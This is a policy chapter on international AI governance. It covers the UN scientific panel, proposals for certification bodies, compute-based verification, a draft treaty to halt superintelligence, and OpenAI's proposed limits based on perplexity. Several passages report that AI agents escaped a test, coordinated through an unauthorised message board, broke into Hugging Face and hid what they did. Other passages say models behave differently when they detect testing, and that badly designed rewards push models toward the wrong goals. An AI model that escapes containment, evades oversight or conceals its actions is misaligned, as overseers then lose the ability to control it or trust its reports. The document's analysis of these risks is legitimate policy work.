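Fear of falling behind a foreign rival similarly discourages strict rules, as in the example of two states that both race. Kratsios described the American government's AI plan as a strategy for winning the race. Some rules, however, barely reduce a country's lead. A 30-day review delays a model's release, but the developer can keep working on the next model during the review. Requirements to report incidents or protect whistleblowers hardly slow development. A long pause by one country would reduce its lead much more, so the race is a good argument against such a pause but a poor one against audits.

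A government that regulated AI as well as its own citizens could want would still leave people in other countries exposed. According to Kratsios, more than three-quarters of the billion people who use the leading American AI platforms live outside the United States, and only those who are American citizens can vote there. Shulman and Thornley describe a $1 trillion measure that the United States would not fund alone, although it would save about 5 million lives worldwide on average, at a cost of $200,000 each.

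### How far one market's rules spread

Strict rules in a large market sometimes protect people elsewhere. A company may find it cheaper to follow the strictest rule everywhere than to make two versions of a product, and other governments may copy the rule. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect", after the EU's influence on products such as chemicals.

Few governments have copied the AI Act. Chatham House finds that the Brussels effect "has yet to materialize" in AI, because many countries that might have followed the EU have turned away from strict regulation or towards deals with the United States or China. These countries care more about access to chips and investment than about shared rules.

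The effect on companies may be stronger. Training a frontier model is so expensive that a developer usually sells much the same model everywhere, so any safeguard built into it for Europe also protects users in Brazil. However, a company can limit labels on AI-generated images to European users. Soares reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. But several of them had safety policies before the code existed, so their signatures do not show that the EU changed their behaviour.

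A developer can stay out of a market whose rules it dislikes. Meta has not signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and in 2024 it withheld a version of its Llama model from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. American companies would find it harder to avoid American rules, so those rules would probably do more than European ones to change how companies build their models.

Aviation shows the benefits and risks of relying on the regulator in the country where a product is made. Foreign regulators have long accepted much of the FAA's work on American aircraft, so when the FAA is careful, it protects passengers in other countries too. But the FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, killing 346 people, most of whom were not American. China grounded the plane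 two days before the United States did. A country can ban an unsafe aircraft from its airspace, but it has no comparable way to keep out a cyberattack or an engineered virus that someone abroad has made with AI.

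## International panels and standards bodies for AI

A country that cannot keep out the effects of badly regulated AI has an interest in how other countries regulate it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, describes four kinds of international body that might help, each based on existing organisations. They would address different public goods problems.

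| Model | Precedents | Problem it would address | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI, to assess opportunities and risks | The UN's climate panel | Published knowledge about risks is a public good, so each state would like another to pay for it | There is little research to assess, and governments may interfere |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization, to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance | The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the UN's aviation agency | Safe practice is close to a weakest-link good | States may not join, and standards go out of date quickly |
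| Frontier AI Collaborative, to buy or build AI and share it | The vaccine alliance Gavi | Poorer countries cannot afford advanced AI | Useful systems may also be dangerous |
| AI Safety Project, to do research | The physics laboratory CERN | Safety research is a best-shot good that states underfund | Companies may refuse access to their models |

The Collaborative would distribute access to AI models, which is a private or club good because a company can refuse to sell it. The case for the Collaborative rests on fairness and on the hope that states will accept safety rules in exchange for access.

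Governments have since created a body much like the first of these, and have begun to argue about the second.

### How the climate panel works

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988, assesses published studies and does no research of its own. Governments nominate scientists, who write the assessments and revise their drafts after other experts and governments comment. The 2021 report on the physical science had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers.

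Government delegates then go line by line through a summary of each report. They all have to accept the wording, but any change must be consistent with the scientists' full report. The IPCC tries to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. For example, it estimates how much warming a given amount of emissions would cause, but doesn't tell any country how much to cut.

Line-by-line approval of IPCC summaries makes it awkward for governments to dispute the findings afterwards. It also takes time, and a full set of reports appears only every five to seven years. Agreement on the science has not ended free riding, because a government can accept every finding and still prefer other countries to make the emissions cuts.

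Agreement about AI risk might change behaviour more. In the earlier example of two states, each races if it expects to lose 20 in a disaster but holds back if it expects to lose 40. Scientists who convinced both governments that the higher figure was right would end the race without a treaty.

### The UN's panel on AI

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with a three-year remit. The panel assesses existing research and reports every year. Its 40 members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who worked on the paper by Ho and colleagues, and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

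The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and its first comprehensive one is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). The preliminary report covers AI's effects on jobs, human rights, culture and security as well as the technology itself. UN News' *‘The science is here’* summarises its warnings that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI, and that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, will follow instructions. The panel also found that people in poorer countries use AI much less, and that the many schemes for governing AI rarely measure their own effects.

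The panel has to work much faster than the IPCC. Tanner and colleagues report the panel's estimate that the software tasks AI agents can handle are doubling in size every four to seven months. At that rate, they would grow three- to eightfold in the year between two reports. Over a six-year cycle like the IPCC's, they would grow more than a thousandfold even at the slower rate. The panel warns that governments that wait for clear evidence may get it too late to act.

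Short briefs on particular subjects are one way for the panel to keep up with AI developments. Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts how, in July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped from a test, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The panel published a brief about the incident on 21 September. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施*, it concluded that the agents had knowingly disobeyed safety instructions and hidden what they did. The brief advised developers to limit agents' tools, record and monitor what agents do, and build in ways to cut them off.

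In July the co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the panel's evidence. The September advice is technical, but a regulator could easily turn it into rules that cost companies money. The panel will find it harder to stay out of politics as its advice becomes more useful. One member, Joëlle Barral, is also an executive at Google DeepMind, so members who serve in a personal capacity can still have a stake in the outcome.

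Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023.

| | IPCC | UN panel on AI | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Hundreds of scientists, mostly nominated by governments | 40 experts from every region | About 100 experts |
| Subject | Climate science, effects and remedies | AI's benefits and risks, from farming to loss of control | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI |
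| Role of governments | Approve the summary line by line | Receive the report | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts |
| Timing | Every five to seven years | Yearly, with briefs in between | Yearly, with updates in between |

The two AI reports overlap. Both find gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before they release a system. The UN panel's report adds little evidence to the first, but the panel reports to all 193 member states, and a government that distrusts Western institutions has less reason to dismiss its findings.

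### The Geneva dialogue

The panel presented its preliminary report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Companies, researchers and campaigners took part alongside governments. UN Secretary-General António Guterres named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as the priorities, according to IISD (2026), a research institute that follows UN meetings.

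The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions in the six months before the meeting. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with training, equipment and expertise) first, while most other groups put safety first. This is understandable, because a government without engineers or computers can do little about the safety of models that companies build elsewhere.

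The Dialogue made no binding decisions. Some experts who discussed it two weeks later thought it was too abstract, while others saw it as the first real chance for governments in the global South to shape AI governance. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Unless governments extend the Dialogue, the panel will continue after the forum meant to discuss its findings has ended.

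### Shared tests and shared limits

Some standards need hardly any enforcement. If laboratories everywhere test AI models in the same way, they can use each other's results, and no country gains by using a different method. In Barrett's terms this is a coordination problem. A standard that forbids the release of a dangerous model needs more enforcement, because a country may gain by ignoring it while others comply.

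The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, adopted a standard for comparing general-purpose models in March 2025. In July 2026 it set up groups to work on standards for robots and for verifying the identity of AI agents. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that a Chinese state-backed academy is leading the work on evaluation, and that an executive at the American company Broadcom complained that Western counterparts no longer knew what the ITU was.

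Technical standards can favour some interests over others. A model could pass a safety test that covers only politically sensitive answers and still give good advice on making a virus. Western governments that want tests for catastrophic risks therefore have a reason to send experts to standards meetings, even if they expect no treaty. An ITU official said in Geneva that binding global rules were essentially unachievable in the current political climate.

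### Certifying countries

Robert Trager, an Oxford political scientist and another of Ho's co-authors, has proposed how a standards body might get governments to impose costly safety rules. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), which he wrote with colleagues, proposes an organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. It would judge whether each government's rules met common standards, and governments would inspect their own developers. Members would not import goods made with AI from uncertified countries or export specialised chips to them. The scheme excludes military AI.

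Trager (2026) returned to the idea in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December, arguing that governments could set up such a body within months. The FATF began in 1989 with a short paragraph in a G7 declaration, not a treaty. It has grown from 16 members to 40 and adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks.

The new body would work in four steps.

| Step | What would happen |
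|---|---|
| Set standards | Members agree, for example, to ban models that pose severe biological risks, to make developers accept outside evaluation, and to let AI develop its own successors only under strict supervision |
| Assess countries | The body examines each country's laws, and collects data from leading developers and the companies that supply their computing power |
| Publish the result | It certifies countries that meet the standards and lists those that don't |
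| Limit trade | Members may refuse AI products from listed countries, and refuse to sell them chips, cloud computing or the most capable models |

Trager argues that adoption would be easy to check, because anyone can read American law to see whether companies must report incidents. But a law can have little effect, which is why the FATF's assessors also visit countries and rate how well their laws work. Data from developers and computing companies would have to make up for the lack of visits, and a government that wanted to protect its companies could tell them to provide as little as possible.

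*Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Mark Carney has suggested a "technology stability" board to other leaders. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. That board lists banks whose failure would endanger the financial system, rather than countries with weak regulation. A board closely modelled on it would list the AI developers whose failures could do the most harm and ask their governments to require extra safeguards.

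### A substitute for dollars

Listing a country as falling short of international standards works in finance because banks need dollars and fear American fines, and in aviation because airlines need to land in other countries. In May 2021 the FAA, the American aviation regulator, found that Mexico's regulator did not meet standards set by the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency. The FAA imposed the penalty itself. It let Mexican airlines keep their existing flights to the United States but barred them from adding new ones until it restored Mexico's safety rating in September 2023.

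People can use an AI model without it physically entering their country. A company can sell access over the internet, and anyone can copy a model whose weights are public. Trade limits would mostly affect companies that sell openly to large customers, which would include the leading developers but not criminals.

Access to advanced chips is the closest substitute for access to dollars, because very few countries can supply what is needed to make the chips. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits, Germany makes optical equipment, South Korea makes memory, and Japan and Taiwan supply materials. Trager suggests that each could refuse to sell to listed countries.

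Cutting a country off from new chips would take effect more slowly than cutting a bank off from dollars. A bank that loses its dollar account is in trouble the same day, whereas a country that cannot buy new chips can keep using its old ones while it learns to make better ones. Within a year of the United States tightening its chip controls on China, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making chips of a kind the controls were meant to block, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*.

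China still has only about a fifth as much of the world's top AI computing power as the United States. The controls may be one reason, and lower private investment is another. American private investment in AI was $286 billion in 2025, compared with $12 billion in China, according to Perfil's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA* (2026). A threat to withhold chips is also less persuasive to China because it already cannot buy the best ones. An offer to relax the controls might be a stronger reason for it to join.

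The countries that control these supplies would probably not use them against the United States. In June 2026 Germany and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing the supply of chips and minerals, and Taiwan endorsed its principles. All three also depend heavily on American military protection.

Smaller powers could instead use their markets. In *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, LaForge and Orr (2026) suggest that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members require testing before release and independent audits for access to their combined markets. Countries whose markets are too small to influence developers alone could do so together, but only if enough of them join. Suppose the rules would cost American developers 10 units a year, and each of 20 countries brings them 1 unit a year in profit. If ten countries threaten to close their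 markets, the threatened loss only equals the cost of the rules, but if eleven do, complying is cheaper than losing those markets.

The eleven countries have to carry out the threat only if the developers don't believe it, but they would then have to stop using some of the best AI models. Suppose this costs each country 2 a year. Each will then be tempted to exempt its own businesses, and the threat fails as soon as two of them do. In Nordhaus's climate club, by contrast, the tariff usually earns money for the countries that impose it.

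### Would the United States or China be listed?

The United States and China would probably both fail the standards Trager suggests at present. No US federal law requires developers to accept outside evaluation, and China's security assessments do not cover models that a company uses only internally, including any that help build the next model.

Neither the United States nor China is likely to appear on a list, just as no G7 country has ever appeared on the FATF's grey list. A body that needed American and Chinese support would be under pressure to write standards that both countries already met. It might then list only countries with weak regulators and no frontier developers, which would do very little for safety.

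Trager thinks that the two largest AI powers would probably join, particularly if their trading partners did. Governments agreed to common capital rules for banks in the 1980s partly because they preferred writing the rules to having others impose them. But the United States and Britain, which had the largest financial centres, were the ones threatening to impose rules. With AI, smaller countries would have to make that threat against the two largest powers.

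A standards body might still be useful if it listed neither the United States nor China. It could publish a comparison of American and Chinese rules for legislators, insurers and customers in both countries to use. The Basel Committee's grades carry no penalty either, but they make it harder for a government to claim falsely that it follows the standard. The two governments are also willing to cooperate directly on some matters. In September 2026 they reached a narrow deal on AI incidents, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

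### Who has signed what

Speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements at the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, compared with five statements four years earlier. Governments have backed several initiatives since the summer.

| Initiative | What it would do | Supporters | Not among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), July 2026 | Promote AI development and governance from a headquarters in Shanghai | 29 founding members, including China, Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan | United States |
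| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Require tests before release, share incident reports and explore a new institution | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission | At the launch: United States, China, Britain, France, India, Japan |
| Paris Call for AI safety, November 2026 | Expand independent evaluation and warn of serious incidents | At first France, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, with several AI companies | Among the first six: United States, China, Britain, Japan |
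| Bridgetown call, November 2026 | Begin talks on a common framework for managing AI risks | The UN and Barbados, which hosted the summit | – |

Finland and Norway organised the September call. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 signatories, including Germany, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Two are Finnish, so the press reports of 22 countries were wrong. The signatories want UN members to explore an institution that would set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when AI passes certain levels of capability. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the statement neither defines those levels nor creates an agency. By late October more than 30 leaders had endorsed the call.

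The organisers deliberately did not ask for a pause in AI development, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would prefer the new institution to belong to the UN, but left its form open so that governments hostile to the UN would not reject it for that reason. The American government is not yet persuaded. Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

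AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, objected that a global agreement would take years, while the EU and the United States could already punish careless companies under existing laws, as cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports. That is a good reason to enforce those laws now, but countries still need to cooperate because national and EU authorities have little power over some developers, such as a Chinese laboratory in the American case or a company that doesn't offer its model in Europe in the EU's.

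The Paris Call began at a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron held on 9 November. Developers promised to publish their models' known risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate the models and build in ways to stop them, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm across borders. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed, the news site Arab48 reports. The American treasury secretary and the British and Japanese prime ministers took part, but their countries were not among the first six to sign.

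The French announcement set no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Two weeks later, according to dpa-AFX, Macron said that 18 heads of state and government had signed the call, and he argued that companies should have to accept its principles to sell in a market. That requirement would bring the call closer to Trager's scheme, but no government has yet imposed it.

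Macron spoke by video to the Bridgetown summit in Barbados, where Guterres asked UN members to start talks on a common AI safety framework. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that independent oversight mechanisms would support the framework. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to begin the talks.

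Kazakhstan signed both the agreement that founded WAICO and the September call, and has also joined Pax Silica. It can support Chinese, European and American initiatives at once because none of them requires much of it yet. Long lists of signatories are therefore weak evidence that governments would accept burdensome rules.

### A voice and access for poorer states

Poorer states want a say in the rules and access to the technology. In February 2026 India hosted the first global AI summit in a developing country. The resulting New Delhi Declaration emphasises affordable internet connections, training and computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Summit in India concludes with 86 countries signing New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The United States and China both signed the declaration, which is not binding. Signing it lets the American government support wider use of AI while rejecting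 global governance.

They complain that others usually write the rules first. The Global Partnership on AI, which the OECD hosts, is open to new members, but they must endorse principles that many of them did not help draft. The writer in Perfil, who presented those principles to the G20 in 2019, now makes this criticism. A certification body modelled on the FATF would have the same fault if a few dozen countries wrote standards for about 200.

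| Design | Say in the rules | Access to AI |
|---|---|---|
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Every state can speak, and the experts come from every region | A network of 27 training centres, and a proposed fund |
| Certification body | Members decide; others have to comply or lose trade | Certified countries can buy chips and models |
| WAICO | Members take part, in an organisation that China proposed and hosts | Chinese training and technical cooperation |
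| Frontier AI Collaborative | Depends on who pays for it and who governs it | Its main purpose |

The UN gives poorer states the strongest voice but makes decisions hard to reach. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said in Geneva that agreement among 193 members was "almost impossible". The UN also has little AI to share, and its proposed fund would depend on voluntary contributions. Reliance on such contributions has left poorer countries short of money for disease surveillance.

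Certification could make access worse for some countries. A state with few trained officials might fail an assessment even though nobody there can build a frontier model. This has happened to many of the least developed countries under money-laundering rules. A fairer body would pay for the regulators it requires and ask less of countries that only use AI. Ho and colleagues suggest offering technical help and access to AI as rewards for taking part.

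China presents WAICO as an answer to both demands. *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reports that Guterres said at the launch that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". The National Institute for Public Policy, an American research group, calls WAICO a structure in which China sets the rules. Either way, China is offering something that governments asked for in Geneva. President Xi Jinping promised 5,000 training places for developing countries, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). That averages fewer than 50 places each for more than a hundred countries, but even a few would make a noticeable difference to a ministry with no AI specialists.

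Wider access can also conflict with safety. Ho and colleagues warn that a body that distributed the most capable models could spread dangerous abilities too. This matters less for many of the uses that poorer countries want most, since a health service that needs help with translation or reading X-rays does not need a model that can design a virus. Ho and colleagues also doubt that access to models would be enough, because people need electricity, internet access and training to use them. About 2.2 billion people are still offline.

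## International inspection, limits and joint laboratories for AI

None of the AI statements that governments signed in 2026 lets foreign inspectors into a data centre or obliges anyone to stop training a model. Stronger proposals would do one or both, and are usually based on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material into weapons. OpenAI's 2023 post *governance of superintelligence* argued that the most powerful AI projects would probably need a similar agency eventually. António Guterres backed the idea that year, according to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023).

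### What nuclear inspectors can see

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the IAEA check all their nuclear material. Each government declares what it has and where. Inspectors compare the declaration with each plant's records, weigh and sample the material, seal containers and leave cameras running between visits. For each plant they calculate

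material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

The result should be close to zero. The agency aims to detect the loss of roughly enough material for one bomb, which it puts at 8 kg of plutonium. Weighing alone cannot always detect a loss that small. At a plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1 per cent is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs, so inspectors there also depend on seals and cameras.

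*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that the agency checks whether declarations are both correct and complete. It has been better at checking correctness. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion, but inspectors' samples showed that it had done so several times. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq left a secret weapons programme out of its declaration and ran part of it at a site that inspectors visited regularly. They missed it because they looked only at declared material. Most countries have since accepted a protocol that gives inspectors wider access. Even so, an Iranian opposition group, rather than the agency, revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002.

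Nuclear inspectors cannot stop a violation they discover. North Korea refused to let them into two suspected nuclear waste sites, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which could no longer confirm where about 440 kg of highly enriched uranium was.

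The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts the five countries that already had nuclear weapons, including the United States and China, which admit inspectors only to sites they choose. An AI agreement would have to start with the countries that lead in AI, so a closer precedent is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their medium-range missiles. Each stationed inspectors at the gate of one of the other's missile factories for 13 years.

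### Counting chips instead of software

Nuclear material is easier to track than an AI model. It is scarce and radioactive, enriching uranium takes a large plant, and removing a kilogram leaves a store a kilogram short. Copying a model leaves the original in place, and the copy may fit on a pocket-sized drive. In this respect, software is more like a germ, which a laboratory can grow from a few cells. The treaty that bans biological weapons has no formal verification system, and the Soviet Union secretly employed tens of thousands of people on a weapons programme that violated it.

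Chips resemble uranium as a target for inspection, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make and which use a great deal of electricity. Many proposals therefore set a compute threshold, which *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) defines as the amount of computing above which a violation becomes possible. Inspectors then have to account for all computing above that level. The threshold is usually measured in FLOPs, each of which is a single arithmetic operation.

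It is hard for outsiders to determine the right training-compute threshold for regulating AI. Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ FLOP, far less than outsiders had estimated. California's frontier AI law applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, so it could fail to cover some of the world's most capable models.

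The computing threshold also has to keep falling. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little from year to year, but better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given level of AI ability by about two-thirds a year. At that rate, if a model takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today, an equally capable one would take about 10²² in a little over four years.

### Ways to check an AI agreement

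An agreement might cover how many chips a country has, whether anyone is using them for a large training run, whether developers test models before release, and how much AI research AI systems do themselves. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, surveys ways to check compliance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, from the same month, describes six layers of checks that a cheat would have to get past: one built into the chips, two that use separate devices attached to them, and three that rely on people, such as whistleblowers. Engineers have yet to build or stress-test much of the equipment.

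| Method | What it measures | Who sees the result | How it could fail | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips from the factory | Number, type and location of chips | Chip makers and national authorities, who could share a register | Smuggling, or chips sold before tracking began | Could start now |
| Inspecting data centres | Chips present and electricity used | Inspectors on site | A government hides a site, or many small sites train a model together | Could start once states admit inspectors |
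| Devices attached to chips | Whether traffic between chips looks like training | Inspectors, ideally as a yes or no | Tampering, or training that looks like ordinary use | Needs development |
| Features inside chips | Location and type of work | The owner and inspectors | The owner alters the chip or refuses updates | Early, and best suited to future chips |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Whether a declared run happened as described | Inspectors with access to the developer's data | Cannot find an undeclared run | Unproven for frontier models |
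| Interviews and whistleblowers | What researchers are working on | Inspectors or foreign governments | Fear, loyalty or a very small secret team | Could start now, but weakest in police states |

Random checks can work well if the developer has declared the training run. If a developer saves copies of a model throughout training and falsifies 5 per cent of the record, inspectors who repeat 60 randomly chosen segments have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that is false. But if the forbidden run took place elsewhere, they would have the same difficulty as the inspectors in Iraq.

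Small data centres are a weakness for the same reason. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers exempting sites with too few chips for a large training run, but warns that developers are getting better at training one model across many sites. It also suggests that chips that can run AI models but are very inefficient at training them would help. The specialised chips now on sale are still too good at training.

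A digital fingerprint of a model's weights can show that a company released the same model it tested, but not that the test was any good. Some models also behave differently when there are signs that they are being tested. Research by AI systems is probably the hardest thing to check, because an AI agent improving a training method writes code in much the same way, and on the same chips, as one fixing a shop's website. To tell the two apart, inspectors would have to read the agents' work, which would expose the company's most valuable secrets.

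Cryptographers are working on this conflict between inspection and secrecy. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a computer did a calculation correctly without revealing the data. But according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the versions applied to AI so far reveal a model's architecture, which companies guard closely.

### A treaty to halt superintelligence

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* sets out a draft moratorium on dangerous AI development that borrows principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

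The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone, has since written a much more detailed treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, with both countries as the first members of its executive council.

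| Size of a new training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring, using known methods only |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |

The upper limit on computing is low, at about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for R1, a model it released in January 2025. People could still use existing models, and companies could still develop narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

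The draft would require anyone with computing power greater than that of 16 H100s, which are widely used Nvidia chips, to keep the hardware in a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so at half that speed, 16 would take roughly four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A hundred such clusters, hidden in different places and costing about $50 million in total, could reach it in two weeks if the owner could link them efficiently. To enforce the draft, governments would therefore have to find most of the chips already sold, as well as track new ones.

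It also bans research that would make general AI more capable or undermine the inspections. Without such a ban, better algorithms would weaken the limits on chips, and ordinary home computers could eventually be powerful enough for dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues think checking compliance is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The halt might last for decades, until alignment researchers, who try to make AI pursue the goals people intend, had a long record of success.

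### Cheating, power and lost benefits

States may cheat on limits they have agreed to. In the earlier race example, compared with both states being cautious, a state gained 1 by going fast while its rival was cautious, and each lost 4 if both raced. If a discovered cheat always provoked its rival into racing, a state could expect to gain from cheating only when the chance of discovery was below 20 per cent, so inspections would not have to be very good. But if superintelligence brought lasting dominance, so that a successful cheat ended up with 18 units instead of 3, inspectors would need an 80 per cent chance of catching it in time.

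A country could also openly withdraw from the treaty and use the chips it already had, which Scher and colleagues admit might give other members little time to react. If governments scrapped existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but the world would lose much of the AI it uses now. The draft treaty instead keeps the chips and relies on inspection and enforcement.

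Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting a forbidden project by other means, possibly sabotage or bombing. Force might work against a small country, although the attacks on Iran left inspectors knowing less than before. Using it against the United States or China could start a nuclear war, so the treaty would depend on both countries continuing to believe that superintelligence is too dangerous to build.

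Governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. This is a good argument for anyone who expects a company to build such a system soon and manage to control it. It is less reassuring to other countries, which would have to accept limits set by a council that began with two members.

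A halt would also delay any benefits of advanced AI. Suppose AI could prevent a tenth of the world's 60 million deaths a year. A 20-year delay would then lead to 120 million deaths that AI would have prevented. With 8 billion people alive, the halt would save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 1.5 percentage points. If AI could prevent half of all deaths, the halt would have to lower that chance by more than 7.5 points. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the risk of extinction at around 10 per cent. A risk that high would justify a long halt even in the second case, but only if the halt removed most of the risk.

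Some AI companies hope for a much shorter delay, in which AI systems do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues respond that early systems may not be good enough to solve alignment, and that people may not be able to trust any that are good enough.

Timing is a more awkward problem for the draft treaty. Its controls apply mainly to training, on the assumption that governments will act before AI can automate much of AI research. Once such systems exist, inspectors would also have to control how people use them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist yet, and propose starting with confidence-building and transparency.

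### Limits that rise with safety

OpenAI has proposed limits that would rise over time. On 22 November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers commit not to cross common limits until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a set milestone, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). He thinks AI could help produce fundamental advances in training as soon as 2027, and that these could outpace improvements in monitoring.

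OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, expanded on the idea eight days later. They want to limit how capable AI becomes relative to people, and to loosen the limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. They wrote that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, and had lost ground to competitors as a result. A shared limit would hold competitors back too. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman's post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

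OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each step, gives the next word or part of a word a probability p:

perplexity = e^L, where L is the average of −ln p

A model that always gave the right word a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Developers usually record the loss, L. Unlike a count of FLOP, the loss falls when algorithms improve, so a limit based on it would not need constant revision to keep up with better algorithms.

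Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan supports shared measures but points out that loss covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for doing tasks well. Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models show that this can greatly increase a model's abilities while the loss stays almost the same.

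| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, calculated the capability scores, but the loss figures come from OpenAI.

The measure is also easy to game, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026). A company could stay within the limit by training a weaker base model and compensating with reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that badly designed rewards can train a model to maximize scores or pursue the wrong goals, so the limit might push companies towards more dangerous methods. thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that companies' scores are hard to compare because they divide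 text into tokens differently and test on different data.

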